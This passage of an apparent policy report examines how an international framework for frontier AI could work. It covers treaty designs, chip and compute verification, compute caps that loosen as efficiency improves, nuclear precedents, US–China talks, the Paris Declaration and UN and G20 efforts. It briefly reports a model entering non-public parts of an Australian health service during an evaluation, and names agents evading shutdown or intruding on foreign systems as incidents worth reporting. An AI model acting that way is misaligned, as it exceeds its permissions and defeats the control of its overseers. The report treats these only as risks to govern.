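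The United States proposed a similar monopoly for atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. A monopoly would also put enormous power in one place. If its safety methods were wrong, no other laboratory would be working on better ones, and if one government gained control of it, the others would have nothing to bargain with.

| Design | Goal it mainly serves | Main powers | Weakest point |
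|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Protection from harm, with trade kept open | Import bans, refusal of chips | Leaves out military AI; one large market could bring it down by leaving |
| AI agency and chip agreement | Safe development and shared benefits, among allies first | Safeguards, monitoring, refusal of chips | Probably leaves out China |
| Framework convention | Whatever the protocols say | Few at first | The protocols may come late or never |
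| Overlapping bodies | Several goals at once | Mostly advice and standards | Nobody can impose consequences |
| Conditional treaty | Human control and preventing misuse | Audits, pauses in training | Depends on tests that cannot show a model is safe |
| Halt with computing caps | Human control | Bans on training and research, inspections, sanctions | A fixed cap permits more every year |
| Audited limits on the process | Mutual restraint | Verification, reports, independent audits | A laboratory can follow the process and still build a dangerous model |
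| International monopoly | Human control, an end to racing | Sole right to develop the most advanced AI | Concentrates power |

Several of these arrangements could coexist. A conditional treaty between the United States and China could use certification to bring in other countries, and both could rely on an existing scientific panel. A monopoly depends on a single body, so it is harder to combine with a regime complex, which needs many.

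### Checking a rival without learning its secrets

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that a trusted system of verification could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of frontier AI. The difficulty is checking on a rival while both sides keep their most important secrets. The Oxford researchers compare these secrets to the Coca-Cola formula, though a frontier model's weights would be considerably more valuable to steal.

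The easiest monitoring methods reveal the least about how chips are used. Customs records show where chips went, and satellites can find a large data centre by its heat, but neither shows what the chips are computing. On-site inspectors could learn more, but they would also have more opportunity to steal secrets. Devices built into the chips might one day report how they are used without revealing the details of the computation, but this needs further research.

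Belfield describes one such device, which checks where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. This can show that a chip sold to the Netherlands is not in Beijing, but it cannot show what anyone is using the chip for.

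*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers, because each has gaps. If each approach had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or just under 5%, so together they would catch about 95% of violations. That figure assumes the failures are unrelated, but a government that controls the buildings, the guards and the whistleblowers' families can make several methods fail at once.

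Tests of a model's abilities would also need verification, because a country could show inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms describes techniques that could catch such a switch. MIRI expects simple versions soon, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

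*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is fairly optimistic about verifying some agreements, but much less so about verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement on training frontier models is easier to verify than one on how armies use them, because inspectors can visit data centres but armies will not hand over their drones.

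### A cap that loosens by itself

Many proposals limit computing because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the thresholds for regulation range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Any computing threshold negotiators choose will correspond to more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes *C* operations to train today would take *C*/6<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The requirement would fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations in log 100 ÷ log 6 years, or about 2.6 years.

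| Years from now | Operations needed for a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> today | What a fixed cap of 10<sup>24</sup> permits, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

In the third year, a company could lawfully train a model that would have exceeded the initial cap by a factor of 100.

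Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty with its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, the figure in California's law, would not have covered those models. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high, so other governments could not have relied on them to judge whether Anthropic was keeping to a cap.

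The obvious remedy is to lower the cap regularly. One proposal in the review would have states meet at least once a year to do this, and another would revise thresholds every couple of months. If a fixed cap loosens sixfold a year, a cap revised annually would be six times too loose by the end of the year, while one revised every two months would never be more than about 35% too loose. Diplomats rarely reach agreements that often, so the treaty would need a technical body with the power to change the cap, or a schedule that lowers it automatically.

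Another difficulty is that lowering the cap eventually affects ordinary computers. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, anyone could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, the 16 can do about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. After three years of sixfold annual gains, that would be enough to train a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. Sixteen chips might not have enough memory for such a model, and some of the gains may not carry over to small clusters, but the allowance would still have to shrink.

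Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, which is why they want to restrict research as well as computing. They used an older estimate of threefold gains a year, which would stretch the 2.6 years to 4.2. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes restricting research more feasible than it sounds. But they warn that if companies train AI that can do much of the research itself, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. OpenAI's chief scientist already describes models that carry out research projects, so a halt in 2026 would probably need more intrusive checks than the halt they designed in 2025.

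Measuring computing power could still be useful if inspectors counted more of it. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because a laboratory runs many experiments besides its final training run. Inspectors could limit or monitor all the chips a company uses, which would be harder to evade than a limit on a single run. This would also slow the gains in efficiency, but it would cover a great deal of harmless work.

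### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA for superintelligence in 2023, and many people have repeated or attacked the idea since. Belfield answers three common criticisms. The first is that governments do not agree about the danger, and he replies that testing models will produce the evidence they lack. The second is that AI is only software, and he replies that training it takes huge buildings, a lot of electricity and rare chips. He notes that each of the goods on one nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The third is that the IAEA failed, which he rejects. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are still only nine, though the agency can take only part of the credit.

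The reply about software is only half right. Making a frontier model resembles enriching uranium, but a finished model does not resemble a bomb. A thief who copies a model's weights can make a thousand more copies, and the owner may never notice, whereas stolen uranium can't be copied and its owner knows it is gone. Controls on chips would make it harder to run the copied models at scale but could not get them back.

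A threshold for AI training would also go out of date faster than one for nuclear material. For decades, the IAEA's safeguards have treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly what a country would need for a bomb. If bomb-making improved as fast as AI training, that figure would fall to a quarter of a kilogram in 2.6 years, and inspectors would have to detect much smaller quantities.

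Trager and colleagues raise what may be the most serious problem, which is that the countries leading in AI are the ones that most need inspecting. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, by contrast, inspectors verify the claims of countries that do not have nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. The IAEA can also refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

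Sharing the benefits also has risks. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency that gave countries processors for hospitals would have to make sure nobody later used them to train AI for other purposes.

### What other security agreements teach

Negotiators can draw on more than one precedent. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil and colleagues examined the purpose, powers and governance of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports of sensitive goods, as well as cases in which states broke each agreement's rules. They stress strong verification, a balance of power among members, ways to adapt to new technology, care in sharing benefits, incentives to take part, and effective enforcement.

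Some of the agreements they chose clearly failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. When negotiators tried to add verification in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against it because they feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield notes. AI companies could make the same objection.

Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites from it. The agency then began to consider intelligence from member states, while keeping its own ability to check it. An AI inspectorate that visited only the data centres on a government's list could miss hidden ones in the same way.

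Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers exports of arms and sensitive technology, update its control list by consensus. That rule would be a poor model for a computing cap because it lets one country block a change.

These are only a few cases, and no one can say for certain which feature made an agreement work. But a much broader 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, though those on trade and finance did better. This favours designs that make access to markets or chips depend on compliance.

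The START treaties between Washington and Moscow are probably a closer precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China than the IAEA, because the two leading powers inspected each other. Under the last of them, New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Still, inspections worked for years between governments that did not trust each other, partly because missiles and bombers are large and easy to count. Negotiators on AI would need to find something that is equally easy to count and does not become six times as powerful in a year.

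## Whether the major powers would accept such a framework

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has agreed to let the other inspect its laboratories, or to accept a penalty for breaking a promise about AI. Some other governments have gone further, but few companies that build frontier models are based in their countries.

### What companies and governments asked for at the UN

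At the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On September 23, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise.

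The company heads asked for more rules than the American government would accept. According to Xinhua, Altman said that companies should build a system only if they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to evaluate frontier models and verify what others do. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident. He also called for licensing frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

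BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to the market. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected anything resembling global governance, while China took the opposite side. A day earlier, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common principles and standards, so that governments get the transparency and access they need (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)).

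China gives up little by supporting global rules as long as the United States blocks them, so its support does not show that it would accept a framework. Its position will be tested only when somebody proposes sending foreign inspectors to a Chinese data centre.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after the Council meeting, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed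 to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use it.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Some experts still thought the small steps were important, because working groups can stop a problem from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the U.S. and Chinese governments need to be talking regularly before a serious problem occurs.

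So far the channel is little more than an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents the governments should report, or what either should do after an alert. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the dialogue to cover testing before release and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary did not list those subjects.

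It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said their countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report of his remarks, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no separate session of the dialogue. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but it can hardly have replaced a meeting of people who test models.

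BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety, but Bessent described only the military point. That point is wider than the one Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also very hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell whether an officer thought about a computer's recommendation before approving it.

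Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that the leaders left open. The United States is therefore trying to cooperate with China on accidents while slowing its progress. These aims are compatible, but they give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that any American safety proposal is another way to hold China back.

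### The Paris Declaration

On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed a much broader declaration in Paris, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had been missing from the Call for Control when Finland published it in September, so support for some kind of agreement had grown.

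The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese company. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do this, a ministry in Freetown could compare models without testing each one itself.

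Developers also commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This is probably the most valuable promise in the text, because it covers the internal models that the EU's AI Act may miss. But the declaration does not say who could order a shutdown.

Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, which lets a company decline an evaluator it dislikes. The signatories "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but this wording would not give victims grounds to sue anyone.

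### The UN's dialogue and Britain's plan

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, has the widest membership but the fewest commitments. The scientific panel released its preliminary report there. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), Guterres announced several measures, including a pledge on child safety, an initiative to make AI's environmental effects more transparent and a network for building countries' AI capacity. None of these measures would let one country check what another's laboratories are doing.

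In Bridgetown in November, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to Xinhua's summary, he said countries need a shared understanding of new risks, credible and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A year is very short for a treaty, but it might be enough for a text on reporting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

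Britain's plan is further along in some respects. On November 30, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety as the aim of the G20 presidency (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would have four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham told a committee of MPs that independent experts might be embedded in the laboratories (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). He also offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

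The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement, because the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union are all members. Trump and Xi also plan to meet in Miami. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the group works by consensus, so the United States could insist on weaker wording.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain describes itself as an "honest broker". It would be in a stronger position if it had adopted the rules it recommends. Its institute cannot require companies to do anything, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain has a good reason to wait, since a purely British rule could push companies elsewhere, but other governments could use the same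 reason to wait for Britain.

The Foreign Office has promised full details of its G20 priorities, but only after the Miami summit (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in early December, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control over AI but needs the support of the United States and China.

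### What is missing

The table compares these efforts with the eight parts that a full framework would need. The last two columns describe proposals.

| Part | US–China channel and dialogue | Paris Declaration | UN Dialogue and panel | Guterres's framework | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Managing shared risks | Safe adoption | Broad | Managing risks | Human control |
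| Scientific assessment | No | Shared test results | Yes | Proposed | Not stated |
| Test standards | Exchange of methods expected | Promised | No | Proposed | Details due before Miami |
| Incident reporting | Agreed, without a threshold | Partly | No | Proposed | Proposed |
| Verification | No | Of companies that agree to it | No | Unclear | Of companies |
| Consequences | No | No | No | Not stated | Not stated |
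| Reason to join | Warning of accidents | Shared tools and results | A voice for every country | Possibly funding | British testing expertise |
| Way to revise | Further talks | No procedure | Only one more session planned | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the efforts gives one government a way to check another, so the entries on verification make the situation look better than it is. The Paris and Manchester efforts are about experts checking companies. This would help catch a careless laboratory, but China still would not know whether the American government was secretly allowing a forbidden training run.

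Governments have mostly accepted the parts of the framework that leave them free to act as they choose. They can share test results or receive a warning and still release any model they want. The remaining parts would take away some of that freedom, so progress on the easier parts is only weak evidence that governments will accept the others. That progress does make the others more feasible, because inspectors would need common tests and a shared definition of an incident before they could enforce anything.

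### A deal between the two leading powers

The United States and China could settle the main points of a fuller framework between themselves. They have most of the computing power, and each would need to trust and monitor only one other government. If they agreed on a limit, few countries could break it for long. An agreement among only the other countries would leave most frontier development untouched.

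MacCarthy and Schonander argue for starting small. Technical experts would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable software. The two countries would act in "parallel", each for its own reasons, rather than negotiate, and export controls would stay off the agenda. Discussions of red lines could come later, once the two sides trusted each other more.

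Others want more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. They also cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the talks could define red lines for cyber operations and model theft.

Parallel action can work for some safety measures and fail for others. Suppose that testing a model before release costs a country $1 billion and prevents $2 billion in damage there. The country gains from testing regardless of what its rival does, so it only needs to learn how to test well. Now suppose that pausing training costs a country $5 billion, and that each country's pause prevents $3 billion in damage in both countries. A country that pauses alone loses $2 billion. If both pause, each gains $1 billion, but either could gain $3 billion by letting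 the other pause alone. Technical exchanges could therefore spread testing, but a pause would need the verification and penalties that MacCarthy and Schonander leave out.

The other drawback is that two governments would make rules for everyone. They might choose a threshold that suited their own companies, and the rest of the world would have little reason to accept it as legitimate. The arrangement also depends heavily on two leaders continuing to get on well. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so even the narrow version could stall.

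### A coalition that others join later

A group of willing countries can start without waiting for the United States or China. It can write standards, test them on real models and fix the mistakes. A working system will already exist when either government wants rules, perhaps after an accident.

A coalition can also use access to its markets as leverage. The nine governments that signed in Paris represent roughly a seventh of world economic output, and with the rest of the EU the share would be more than a quarter. Few AI companies would want to lose access to those markets. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relied partly on this kind of pressure. It restricted members' trade in those chemicals with non-members, and every country eventually joined. The Paris Declaration contains no trade conditions, but its members could add some.

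A coalition without the United States is more promising than a list of governments would suggest, because American companies signed in Paris. Anthropic and OpenAI can give British testers access to their models even while the U.S. government rejects global rules. But Washington could stop them with the export controls it used against Anthropic in June, so the coalition can rely on American companies only as long as Washington lets them cooperate.

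China would be harder still to bring in, because it is unlikely to adopt standards written by American allies and has its own rival organisation to promote. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing systems led by the G7 and China could split standards and disrupt supply chains. A Brazilian software company might then have to test the same product twice, and the two systems would still have no way to check each other.

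### A universal process at the UN

The best argument for the UN is that AI failures can hurt countries that no smaller group would invite. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian service that publishes health statistics. Australia had not built the model and did not supervise its maker. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, but a similar failure may do more harm in another country. A universal treaty would give every country that might be harmed a say in the rules, and laboratories could not avoid those rules by moving.

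China already says it prefers the UN, and the scientific panel gives the process a common source of facts. Smaller countries could also bargain together at the UN, whereas they would probably learn the terms of a deal between two powers only after it was made.

Speed is the main difficulty. If every country must agree, the process can move only as fast as the most reluctant one allows, and the Second Committee's split vote in November showed how quickly even a mild text can become a contest between blocs. The Security Council could act faster, but either leading power could veto its decisions. Chan and Alden also warn of "hollowness", the risk that new UN mechanisms will achieve little. The Dialogue could have this problem if its second session in 2027 ends without a text for governments to adopt.

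The Center on International Cooperation suggests that coalitions and the US–China deal might eventually come together in the UN's processes. This seems more realistic than expecting one route to prevail. A coalition is best placed to write standards, and the UN to open them to everyone. But only the US and China can agree to let each other check their largest data centres, so a framework that limits frontier development needs them both.

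### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on goals

Countries can adopt the same measure without sharing the same goal. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a practical result while disagreeing about the reasons for it. For example, two neighbours might both vote for a streetlight, one to deter burglars and the other to avoid tripping over the kerb.

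Incident reporting is a good test of this for AI, because supporters of every goal can want it. If an American company's agents broke into the computers of a Chinese port, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked. Christopher LaRoche warns about this kind of misreading in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes. A quick message from Washington could prevent a crisis. An official who wants to win the AI race would send it to avoid a damaging conflict, and one who fears losing control of AI would send it so that both countries could learn from the failure.

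Governments that disagree about the goal of oversight will also disagree about what counts as an incident. The Australian case would count if the goal is to keep AI under control, because the model went where it had no permission to go. It might not count if the goal is to prevent injury, because there is no evidence that any patient was harmed. A program that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants would count only if the goal is to protect rights. A government that puts political stability first might want to report a chatbot that helps people organise protests. The two powers could avoid most of these disagreements by listing a few events that both fear, such as an agent that enters another country's systems without permission or keeps running after its operators try to stop it.

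A government also has reasons to stay silent, because reporting honestly means admitting a mistake and may reveal what its best models can do. Worse, a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. The warnings will be much more useful if the sender includes evidence the other side can check, such as records of what the agents did.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached similar agreements as nuclear rivals, even though they disagreed about much else, including what their own weapons were for. In 1971, they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, both signed a convention on reporting nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

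Chernobyl also shows why reporting was relatively easy to agree on. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet government announced the accident, so it could not have stayed secret for long. Other countries may likewise discover AI incidents that damage their computers. But if agents escape their limits inside a company's own network, people abroad may not notice, and those are the incidents other laboratories most need to learn from.

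Powers that agree to report incidents may still disagree about how to respond. If the reporting channel carried five reports of agents evading shutdown in one year, officials who put human control first would want to slow development until researchers understood the cause, while those who put national advantage first might fix the fault and speed up, in case the rival had lost time. Even with the same facts, they would still need to settle which goal came first.

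Even so, the reports could change what people are willing to accept. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, argues that a crisis could make serious international coordination possible if decision-makers have prepared for it. It recommends drafting treaties and smaller agreements in advance, with red lines for unacceptable risks, so that governments can adopt them quickly. The 1986 convention supports this advice. Countries adopted it only five months after the accident, and the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before.
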